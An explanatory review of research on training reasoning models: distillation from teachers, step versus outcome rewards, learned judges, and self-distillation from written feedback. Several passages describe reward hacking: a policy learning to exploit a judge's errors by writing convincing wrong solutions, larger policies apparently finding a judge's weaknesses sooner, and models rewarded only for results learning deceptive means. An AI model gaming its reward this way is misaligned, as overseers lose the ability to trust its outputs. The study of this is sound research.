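*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) measured how hard a solution is to learn by the probability that the student would have written it, rather than by its length, which is a crude measure. Two teachers from different model families answered about 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, one version of the training data kept the answer the student was most likely to have written, and the other kept the least likely one.

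The table gives average accuracy over ten tests, after one pass through the data and after five.

| Student | Likely, one pass | Unlikely, one pass | Likely, five passes | Unlikely, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 21.8% | 13.3% | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| 3 billion | 29.7% | 18.7% | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 44.1% | 35.0% | 47.8% | 45.3% |
| 7 billion | 45.9% | 38.3% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
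| 8 billion | 68.6% | 64.7% | 69.6% | 71.1% |

Every student did better with likely answers after one pass, but the two largest did slightly better with unlikely answers after five. Which kind of answer was better for those two therefore depended on how long they were trained.

The reversal is small, at 1.0 and 1.5 points, and Dang and colleagues reported the best of up to 20 saved versions of each student on each test, so small differences are less trustworthy. The small students' losses are much larger. More training closed much of the gap for the students with 3 and 4 billion parameters, so they may have needed more time as well as more capacity. It closed hardly any of the gap for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, which often ended up repeating the question or a wrong answer.

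The students differed in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter model had specialised in mathematics, the 1.5-billion model had not been trained to follow instructions, and the 4- and 8-billion models came from a newer family. Greater prior skill, rather than size, could therefore explain the pattern. The unlikely answers may also have been longer on average, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole text.

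Dang and colleagues offer a theory for linear classifiers. A student starts with weights w₀ and learns from a teacher with weights w\*. They state that it ends up at

w₀ + P(w\* − w₀)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that the data reveal and the student can represent. This formula is correct for a student that can represent everything, but not in general for a limited one. Suppose the teacher's weights are (2, 1), the only training input is (1, 1), and the student starts at zero and can change only its first weight. The teacher's score for this input is 3, so the student learns a first weight of 3 to match it. The formula gives 2. A limited student can partly make up for what it cannot represent by distorting what it can, which may work on the training inputs and fail on others.

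### What stays in the weights

If small students mostly learn the style of long reasoning, researchers should be able to find that style in their weights and remove it. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* with three students of up to 1 billion parameters. Each student learned through an adapter that could change each weight matrix in at most 16 independent directions.

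The researchers made a series of teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that gives short answers. Once the short-answer model's share is large enough, the blended teacher stops writing long reflections. Students trained on teachers before that point shared about 5 to 8 of the 16 directions, while students trained on later teachers had mostly lost them. All the students trained on the same problems, which every blend had solved.

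The researchers then removed the common directions from the students that had learned from the pure reasoning models. The table gives averages over three pairs of teachers and three students, on 200 problems from MATH.

| Student | Reflective words per 1,000 | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
| Trained on long solutions | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
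| The same, common directions removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |
| Trained on short solutions | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3% |

Training on long solutions had cut the students' accuracy by almost half, but removing part of what they had learned restored most of the lost accuracy. The students had therefore kept most of their original skill. On GSM8K, which was not used in training, the same removal raised accuracy from 34.2% to 47.6%.

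The opposite experiment gave a consistent result. Kim and colleagues added the common directions at double strength to students trained on short solutions, which transferred the habit of reflecting but not the ability to finish a solution. The students wrote words like "wait" much more often, but they finished fewer than 14% of their answers on average, compared with 83% to 95% before.

It is less clear that the common directions are special. With two of the three pairs of teachers, removing these directions made the students behave much as they had before training, so the researchers may simply have undone most of the training. Removing random directions from the same adapter also eliminated most of the reflective words, though usually not as many. The students trained on only about 1,000 to 2,300 solutions, well within the range where Luo and colleagues saw every student get worse, and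 the researchers make no claim about larger training sets. Even the students that learned from short solutions scored a little lower than before training, so for models this small, shorter reasoning avoided most of the damage but did not make the training worthwhile.

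## Experiments comparing step rewards with outcome rewards

The students in those experiments learned by copying another model's solutions. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own attempts and receives an outcome reward for the final answer, process rewards for the separate steps, or both. People cannot score millions of steps, so a second model, the judge, usually supplies the process rewards. The judge also has to be trained, so the capacity of both models matters. Capacity here means the number of parameters or prior skill, which for a policy is how often it can already solve the problems.

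### One wrong solution, scored both ways

In a problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5, so the numerator is 14. The table shows an invented attempt that goes wrong in the fifth step.

| Step | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Call the numerator x | – | 1 |
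| The denominator is 3x − 7 | – | 1 |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | – | 1 |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | – | 1 |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | – | 0 |
| x = 7 | 0 | 0 |

Every step from the first mistake onwards counts as wrong, so the last step gets a 0 even though it follows from the one before.

GRPO, a standard training method, has the policy attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, every token of a right attempt gets a weight of +0.75, and every token of a wrong one gets −0.25. The four correct steps in the table would therefore be penalized as much as the mistake. This partly evens out over many attempts, because the same steps also appear in right solutions. Process rewards locate the mistake immediately. They can also catch a solution that reaches the right answer only because two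 mistakes cancel, which an outcome reward would score as perfect.

### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. Some policies were trained on solutions written by people, which the paper counts as process supervision. Others started with five examples in the prompt and were then trained on their own solutions that had a correct final answer. At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. One reward model was trained to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The other was also trained on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

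Final-answer error is the share of problems answered incorrectly. Reasoning error is the share of solutions with a right answer that contain at least one wrong step.

| Policy's training | Choice of solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
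| Human solutions | Outcome-trained judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process-trained judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from outcome-trained judge | Same judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from process-trained judge | Same judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The kind of supervision had little effect on the final answers but a large effect on the reasoning. When the same judge chose among their outputs, policies trained on final answers made almost three times as many reasoning errors as those trained on human solutions.

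The two judges performed about equally well. The outcome-trained judge's predictions agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the outcome labels it was trained on, so it had learned much of the step information without step labels. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to GSM8K. The reasoning error rates in the last three rows are too uncertain to rank. The 3.8% in the last row would be 0.5% if both raters had to agree on an error and 7.1% if one was enough.

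Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. The process-trained judge learned to predict these labels, and its score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is correct. A ten-step solution scores 0.60 if the judge gives each step a 95% chance of being correct, but 0.06 if it gives one of those steps only 10%. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the judge picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than an outcome-trained judge or a majority vote did.

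The learner in this experiment is the judge. The policy that wrote the solutions stayed the same, so the 78.2% measures how well the judge ranks finished solutions and is not evidence that a policy would learn more from step rewards.

The two large judges had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller judges, pretrained with about 200 times less computation. They used the large process-trained judge in place of human labellers, and trained the small judges on identical sets of 1 to 200 solutions per problem, with either step labels or outcome labels. The judges trained on step labels were better at choosing correct solutions at every amount of data.

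The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so for a correct solution both kinds of label carried the same information. For a wrong solution with ten steps, the position of the first mistake adds at most 3.3 bits to the single bit that marks the solution as wrong. This extra information matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains a mistake. The small judges also benefited from step labels, so using them did not require a model as large as GPT-4.

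Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between judges trained on step labels and those trained on outcome labels. In Lightman and colleagues' own results, a few step labels were about as good as many outcome labels, and Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only about a fiftieth as many solutions as they did.

In both papers, safety was another reason to supervise steps. A model rewarded only for results may learn to get them by deceptive or harmful means, whereas step supervision rewards reasoning that people have checked and can follow.

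### Which policies gain most from a judge

A judge that only chooses among finished solutions can be combined with policies of any size. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for six models on the same 500 MATH problems. The table compares a single attempt with the judge's choice, averaged over sets of 8 to 128 attempts. The process-trained judge is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, with 7 billion parameters.

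| Policy | Single attempt | Process-trained judge | Gain | Gain with outcome-trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 65.8% | 79.9% | +14.1 | +12.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.4% | 83.5% | +6.1 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.2% | 82.4% | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen3, 8 billion | 51.6% | 61.0% | +9.4 | +10.8 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 43.6% | 60.6% | +17.0 | +16.9 |
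| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 69.0% | 77.1% | +8.1 | +6.5 |

Among the three ordinary Qwen3 models, the smallest gained most. But skill seems to matter more than size, because the largest gain overall went to a model with 70 billion parameters that started with the lowest accuracy. Skilled models have less room to improve, but that probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the judge removed 41% of the smallest Qwen3 model's errors and only 15% of the largest one's. Better models may make their errors on harder problems, where the judge is also less reliable.

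These gains are weak evidence for the value of step labels in particular, because an outcome-trained judge produced nearly the same gains. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of judge more directly, on tasks that require several tools, such as a search engine and a calculator. The process-trained judge picked a correct attempt more often than the outcome-trained one, by 19% when an untuned model had written the attempts and by 11% when a fine-tuned model had. This suggests that step labels add more when the policy is weaker, but the comparison covers only one pair of policies.

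A judge can also guide the search before a solution is finished. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps, the judge keeps the most promising partial solutions, and the process repeats. Gan and colleagues tested this with different judges, but only with the 1.7-billion-parameter policy. In the widest search, the policy scored 61.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on a fifth of Lightman and colleagues' step labels, less than the 65.8% it scored in a single attempt without a judge. With an outcome-trained judge of the same size, it scored 74.9%.

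Gan and colleagues' own judge learned from both kinds of label and allowed for later steps repairing earlier mistakes. It reached 79.8% with 4 billion parameters and 70.0% with 1.7 billion. A small policy can therefore gain a lot from search, but only with a capable judge. This experiment did not test whether a larger policy would gain less from beam search.

### Collapse when only the steps count

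Training a policy on a judge's scores is riskier than using them to choose a solution, because the policy changes in response to them. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on process rewards alone, and its answers became shorter until they were only meaningless strings.

Ding and colleagues hypothesize that the collapse occurs because early steps with low scores can outweigh a good step later on. Suppose the first ten tokens of an attempt each have a weight of −0.2, and a valuable token after them has a weight of +1. The total is −1, so training makes the whole sequence less likely, and the policy reaches the valuable token less often. The process rewards contain no signal that the policy has to finish the solution. The collapse they describe comes from a single experiment.

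Their remedy adds the outcome reward to every token. The judge scores segments of an attempt from 0 to 1, and each token in a segment gets the weight

(segment's score − 0.5)/0.289 + (outcome reward − group's average)

where 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If two of eight attempts are right, a segment with a score of 0.3 gets a weight of about +0.06 in a right attempt and −0.94 in a wrong one. A clumsy but necessary step in a right solution is therefore safe.

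Adding step rewards to outcome rewards raised accuracy on the 500 MATH problems from 61.2% to 64.4% for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 69.8% to 72.0% for one with 7 billion. These gains are 16 and 11 problems, a difference too small to show that the smaller policy benefited more.

The remedy also depends heavily on how attempts are divided into segments. Ding and colleagues normally cut an attempt where the policy was least certain of its next token. With segments of equal length, the smaller policy reached only 29.8%, and with random cuts only 2.4%. It had scored 49.8% before this training, with a few examples in the prompt, so process rewards can evidently still make a policy much worse even when combined with outcome rewards.

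### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

In the same formula, a segment with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of about +1.13 in a wrong attempt. If the judge is mistaken about that segment, training teaches the policy to write more segments like it. A judge that is accurate on ordinary solutions can therefore become unreliable during training, as the policy shifts towards the kinds of segments the judge overrates.

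How quickly this happens depends partly on how hard the problem is for the policy. Suppose the judge approves every correct solution and also some convincing wrong ones. On an easy problem, the policy might write a correct solution 60% of the time and a convincing wrong one 2% of the time, so only about 3% of the approved attempts are wrong. On a hard problem, the rates might be 1% and 10%, so about 91% of the approved attempts are wrong. Training on the judge's approval would then mostly teach the policy to be convincing.

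Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a real example. The problem was to find the largest possible value of

(wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²)

for positive numbers. The policy assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 3/4. The right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Apart from that assumption the solution was orderly and plausible, and the judge gave it 0.736 out of 1.

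Their remedy, PROGRS, takes the score of each wrong attempt and subtracts the average score of all wrong attempts at the same problem. The average here was 0.643, so the attempt kept a bonus of only 0.093. Correct attempts keep their full scores. The judge can still rank wrong attempts against each other, but it can't reward them as a group.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS reached 74.9% on the MATH problems using eight attempts per problem, compared with 68.4% for outcome rewards alone. Without the subtraction, the process rewards lowered accuracy to 67.8%. The policy's solutions also became longer on some of the harder tests, which is consistent with the policy learning to raise the judge's scores.

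Rezaei Ravari and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the same 7-billion-parameter judge. The table compares PROGRS with the better of two policies trained on outcome rewards alone, one with 8 attempts per problem and one with 16. The averages over six mathematics tests were calculated from the individual test scores.

| Policy | Test | Outcome rewards | PROGRS | Value |
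|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | MATH | 69.7% | 74.9% | +5.3 |
| 7 billion | MATH | 77.3% | 81.5% | +4.2 |
| 1.5 billion | Average of six | 31.5% | 35.6% | +4.1 |
| 7 billion | Average of six | 42.6% | 42.1% | −0.5 |

The smaller policy gained more, especially on average. Much of the difference comes from the AMC test, which has only 40 problems, but without it the average gains would be 3.5 points for the smaller policy and 1.2 for the larger one. One possible reason is that a judge has more knowledge than a policy a fifth of its size, but not much more than one its own size.

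### How many scores per attempt

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of process rewards directly. An 8-billion-parameter policy solved mathematics problems with the help of a Python interpreter, and a judge based on a model of the same size scored each attempt at 0, 1, 3 or 8 evenly spaced points, in addition to the outcome reward. With k scores, the results roughly followed the curve

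−log(success rate) = 0.41·(k + 1)^(−0.18) + 0.11

This corresponds to success rates of about 59%, 62%, 65% and 68%. The first score therefore added about as much as the last five together. A curve with three fitted constants will pass close to almost any four points, so it summarizes these results but does not reliably predict the success rate with 20 scores.

He and colleagues also estimate that dense rewards help as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts per problem. This is hard to reconcile with the curve. By their formula, doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 would lower the quantity on the left by about 0.02, whereas going from no scores to eight lowers it by 0.13. It is clearer that the scores helped than how much they helped. The experiment with different numbers of scores used only one size of policy, so it can't show which size benefits most.

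### Four policies under one judge

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how a policy's size affects what it learns from an imperfect judge. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters learned to write stories from the choices of a judge with 4 billion parameters, which reasoned in writing before choosing the better of two stories by the same policy. The judge compared whole stories and did not score steps, so this is evidence about learning from a judge, not about step rewards in particular.

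A separate 32-billion-parameter evaluator, not used to train the policies, rated their stories as training progressed. The largest policy's ratings peaked highest but also declined first.

| Policy | Training step with the best stories |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end (about 460) |
| 1.7 billion | Near the end (about 460) |
| 4 billion | About 320 |
| 8 billion | About 130 |

Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause, but a larger policy may find the judge's weaknesses sooner. The table shows that the effect of policy size depends on when training stops, since the largest policy had lost most of its earlier gain by the last step.

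The policy's size did not make the decline inevitable. With a judge of the same size that gave its verdict without written reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter policy was still close to its best at step 450. Its peak rating was about 300 points higher than with the reasoning judge, a lead that corresponds to winning about 85% of comparisons. The smallest policy did slightly better with the reasoning judge, but the difference was within the margin of error.

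Surprisingly, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories written by people. One of them was also better at training a policy partway through its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than later, when it was 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on ordinary examples is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. A judge's size mattered more. Among judges without written reasoning, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, gave the best results for a policy with 4 billion.

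The evaluator comes from the same model family as the judges and was trained on Reddit votes, so its ratings are not a neutral measure of quality. In one run that it rated highly, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. A different model compared the best stories from the two kinds of judge and chose those from the judges without written reasoning in 42 of 80 cases, which shows no clear preference.

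### Policies that never succeed

A policy can also be too weak to learn anything from outcome rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The model failed every attempt, so every reward equalled the group's average, which gave every token a weight of zero. More of the same training would have helped only if the model had eventually succeeded by luck.

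Process rewards seem well suited to this situation, since a failed attempt can still contain good steps. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a puzzle that it never solved. The input lists the connections in a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each, and the model must find the path from the centre to a given end point.

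They tried ordinary training on outcome rewards and three methods meant to cope with rare successes:

| Method | Source of the extra signal | Result on the hard puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Restarts the policy before and after each step and compares success rates | No successes |
| Progress rewards | Does the same with a different model, the prover | No successes |
| Best-of-N training | Rewards the policy if at least one of several attempts is right | No successes |

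All three methods worked on a smaller puzzle with three branches of three points, and so did ordinary training. The model solved this puzzle about 20% of the time at the start. VinePPO needed fewer rounds of training on it than outcome rewards did. On the hard puzzle, all of VinePPO's restarts failed, so every step score was zero. The theory of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply to the hard puzzle, because the model's attempts don't cover a correct solution.

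To address that problem, Prakash and Buvanesh tried two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. These provers gave non-zero scores to roughly half of the steps or more, but the policy still never solved the puzzle, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They think the provers were too different from the policy. A step that helps a prover may not help a policy that can't carry out the rest of the solution, much as a strong teacher's solution can be too hard for a small student.

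A judge trained in advance doesn't need any successful restarts. In another experiment, Gan and colleagues used judges' step scores only for problems on which every attempt had failed. GRPO alone raised a policy's average on six mathematics tests from 59.2% to 63.0%. Of the seven judges they tried, four produced a lower average than GRPO alone, two produced one within 0.3 points of it, and only their own produced a clear improvement, to 65.4%. The policy was already fairly skilled, so the experiment tested step scores on its hardest problems, not on a policy that fails at everything.

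Adding easier puzzles to the training finally enabled the model to learn the hard star puzzle. Ordinary outcome rewards were enough when half of the training puzzles had five branches of five points. Some puzzles were too easy to help. With two branches of five points, the model learned to explore only two branches, and with five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases it still failed the hard puzzles. Mixing all three kinds of easier puzzle with the hard ones worked, so a developer may not need to know the right difficulty in advance. The method requires some version of the task that the model can already solve, and Prakash and Buvanesh tested it with only one model on one kind of puzzle.

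## Experiments with written feedback and model size

A step score shows where an attempt went wrong, but not what the model should have written instead. Written feedback can contain both, and programming environments produce it automatically when code crashes or fails a test. A model benefits only if it can understand the feedback and connect it to its own attempt. Capacity here means the number of parameters or prior skill, especially skill at using text in the prompt.

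### How a model learns from feedback on its own answer

Hübotter and colleagues call their method, in which a model acts as its own self-teacher, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model answers a question x and then re-rates its answer y with the feedback f in the prompt. Training moves its predictions without f towards the self-teacher's by minimising

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

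Here π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Each update treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. Computing probabilities for an existing answer is much faster than writing a new one, so SDPO takes only slightly longer per update than GRPO.

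In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The table gives invented probabilities for the next token after `range(1, n`, treating "+ 1" as one token for simplicity.

| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| + 1 | 90% | 10% | −2.2 |
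| ) | 8% | 88% | +2.4 |

The advantage is the weight that training gives to a token:

log [ probability with feedback / probability without feedback ]

The feedback changes nothing at most other positions, so the advantage there is close to zero. GRPO would give every token of this wrong answer, including the correct ones, the same weight. SDPO also gives weights to tokens the model didn't write, such as the closing bracket, which is the correction.

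### Results on programming problems

Hübotter and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. They seem to have used the same problems for training and testing. Training used a random half of each problem's tests, and the final score used all of them. The scores may therefore reflect how well the model learned these problems more than how well it would do on new ones.

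The self-teacher's prompt usually contained more than an error message. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the prompt also included that solution. The researchers compared different prompts in shorter training runs.

| In the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| The model's own correct solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
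| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

A student trained with error messages alone did about as well as one trained with GRPO, so most of SDPO's advantage depended on combining error messages with solutions. Also showing the self-teacher the failed attempt made it more likely to repeat that attempt.

SDPO differs from GRPO in using feedback and in giving each token its own weight. To separate the two effects, the researchers averaged SDPO's weights over each answer, so that each answer had a single weight, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, but by less than full SDPO did, so both the feedback and the per-token weights helped.

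### Larger models gain more

On the same problems, SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), but its advantage grew with model size. In the older Qwen2.5 family, it did worse than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, the ability to use information in a prompt without further training, which improves with model size. If a weak model misreads an error message, training will lower the probability of tokens that did not cause the error.

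Adding the plain reward should then help weak models most, because it doesn't depend on how well they read. The researchers combined the two kinds of weight:

0.9 × GRPO's advantage + 0.1 × SDPO's advantage

The mixture was clearly better than SDPO alone at 0.6 billion parameters but slightly worse at 8 billion, evidently because the cruder signal diluted a better one for the strongest model.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend with demonstrations instead of feedback. Their self-teacher had an expert's answer to the same question in its prompt. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, where the student learns to reproduce the expert's answers. On chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. Self-distillation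 also took about two and a half times as much computation, which may have contributed to the gains but doesn't explain why it did worse than fine-tuning on the smallest model.

Neither sweep measured in-context learning separately. The larger models also knew more about programming and chemistry, so the trend with model size cannot by itself show whether in-context learning or subject knowledge mattered.

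### Predicting the gain before training

The self-teacher's skill is easy to measure, since it only takes a test of the untrained model with and without the extra context. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, call the difference in accuracy the student–self-teacher gap. They measured it for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench, then trained each model. The self-teacher's prompt contained a correct solution from another attempt and the feedback on the failed one. The results lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98):

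final gain ≈ 1.5 × initial gap − 1.6 points

If the extra context raises a model's accuracy by 10 points, training should raise its accuracy without the context by about 13.5 points. A student can gain more than the initial gap between them because the self-teacher shares the student's weights and improves along with it.

He and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter model with six contexts, ranging from no added text to general programming advice to solutions with feedback. The gap again predicted the gain, with almost the same slope. The number of parameters and the class of functions the model could represent were the same in all six cases, so neither can explain why the model learned more from some contexts than from others. The contexts differed in how much they improved the model's performance when included in the prompt. In this sense, capacity is skill at using context, which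 researchers can measure for each combination of model and context. Size mattered in the first experiment because larger models made better use of the same kind of context.

The gap may still depend on more than reading skill. A model that rarely solves a problem will rarely have a correct solution to put in the self-teacher's prompt, and this shortage may also make the gap small.

The line across model sizes was fitted to four points, and the researchers excluded their runs with 14 billion parameters as inconclusive. For Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, the slope across contexts was only 0.66. Judging by the reported significance level, that line appears to have been fitted to just three contexts. A gap of 10 points would predict a gain of about 15 points for the Qwen model and 7 for Olmo, so the gap alone cannot rank models from different families.

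Hübotter and colleagues' comparison of prompts fits the law less well. The self-teacher was almost equally accurate when it saw only the model's own solution (42.4%) and when it also saw the error message (42.5%), but the student whose teacher saw the error message ended up almost 6 points ahead.

A self-teacher can be useful even when it cannot solve the problem. In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model practise on one very hard problem at a time. The self-teacher's initial accuracy was zero on most of these problems. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs on the nine hardest problems, compared with 42% for repeated attempts without training. GRPO would have had nothing to learn from before the first success. Recognising one mistake in a failed program takes less skill than writing a correct program, and the accuracy gap doesn't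 measure the ability to recognise mistakes.

### How much the self-teacher should see

If small models struggle to use context, they might need a different kind of context from large ones. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition mathematics with five versions of the same reference solution: the full solution, the final answer alone, a named strategy, a framing, and a category. For the previous section's problem about a fraction equal to 2/5, the strategy might be "cross-multiply", the framing "turn the relation between the two numbers into an equation", and the category "algebra, linear equations".

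The table gives the average accuracy on three competitions.

| In the self-teacher's prompt | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The smallest model did best with the full solution, the middle one with a framing, and the largest with a named strategy, which is more specific than a framing, so the best amount of detail did not change steadily with size. Most of the differences are small, and the scores come from the best of eight saved versions of each model on each test. When the researchers repeated three of the conditions with different random seeds, the category beat the full solution by about 1 point at 4 billion parameters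 and 0.5 at 8 billion, with no difference on average at 1.7 billion. The evidence that larger models can do without the full solution is therefore stronger than the evidence that small ones need it.

The full solution changed the self-teacher's predictions most at every model size, but it was not the best context for the two larger models. A large change in predictions is therefore not a sign of good teaching.

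In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) compared teachers without training any students. At points where a student's attempts branched, they estimated how often each next token led to a correct answer. They then calculated the change to the student's predictions that would most improve its chances of answering correctly, and scored how well the change each teacher would cause aligned with it. A score of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and MMLU is the collection of exam questions used to test instruction tuning.

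| Teacher | 0.6 billion, BoolQ | 0.6 billion, MMLU | 1.7 billion, BoolQ | 1.7 billion, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-teacher with full solution | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Self-teacher with summarised solution | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Separate model, 8 billion | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.014 |

For the smaller student, both self-teachers scored higher than the separate model. For the larger student, the separate model scored slightly higher on BoolQ, and a summary worked better than a full solution. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a teacher helps only if the student can follow it, and that the larger student can follow a stronger model's reasoning or fill in what a summary leaves out.

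This resembles the capacity gap, but the evidence is thin. All the scores are close to zero, and most have a margin of error of 0.02 to 0.04, so many of the rankings could be due to chance. The separate model's lead on BoolQ also disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the tokens that mattered most for the answer. The evidence is clearer that teachers gave better guidance on failed attempts than on successful ones, where the student had less to correct.

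### Feedback that follows the student's own steps

A reference solution can differ from a correct attempt in notation, order and wording. A self-teacher that has read the solution may lower the probability of correct tokens just because of these differences. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, replaced the reference solution with a critique that follows the student's attempt step by step.

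In the invented attempt at the fraction problem, the fifth step wrongly turned 5x = 2(3x − 7) into 5x = 6x − 7. A critique in this format would copy the first four steps word for word, replace the fifth with 5x = 6x − 14, and continue in the same style to x = 14. The self-teacher's predictions then match the student's up to the mistake and differ sharply from there. This gives much the same information as a process reward model, without training a separate model to score steps.

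The results depended on which steps the critique copied. When the critique also quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the self-teacher tended to repeat the mistake, and its weights for the wrong tokens were mostly positive. When the critique only said that a step was correct, without copying it, the weights for correct tokens became negative. Kara and Ersoy think both effects occur because language models tend to continue a repeated passage the way it continued the first time. This tendency could also explain why Hübotter and colleagues got worse results when they included the whole failed attempt.

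A student with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 282 problems. The table shows its best results on 30 others, with 12 attempts at each.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Problems where the most common answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Critique of each step | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The critique's advantage over the reference solution in the last column is four problems. The researchers also used these same 30 problems to pick the best saved version of each student, which makes small differences less reliable. The critic was a 32-billion-parameter model with access to the reference solution, so it supplied skill that the student lacked. A small model can apparently learn from written feedback if a stronger model makes that feedback easy to use. The experiment tested only one size of student, so it cannot show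 whether larger models need this help less.

### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

Several groups have found that self-distillation from full solutions fails in mathematics, even for models that read the solutions well. In *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and averaged each model's accuracy over six tests. The last column shows the results for their own method.

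| Parameters | Before training | GRPO | SDPO | Direction-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.5% | 33.8% | 23.6% | 37.7% |
| 4 billion | 31.9% | 45.8% | 32.0% | 49.5% |
| 8 billion | 33.0% | 46.5% | 33.0% | 52.5% |

SDPO added almost nothing at any model size, while GRPO added 10 to 14 points. The advantage that SDPO gained with model size on programming problems did not appear here.

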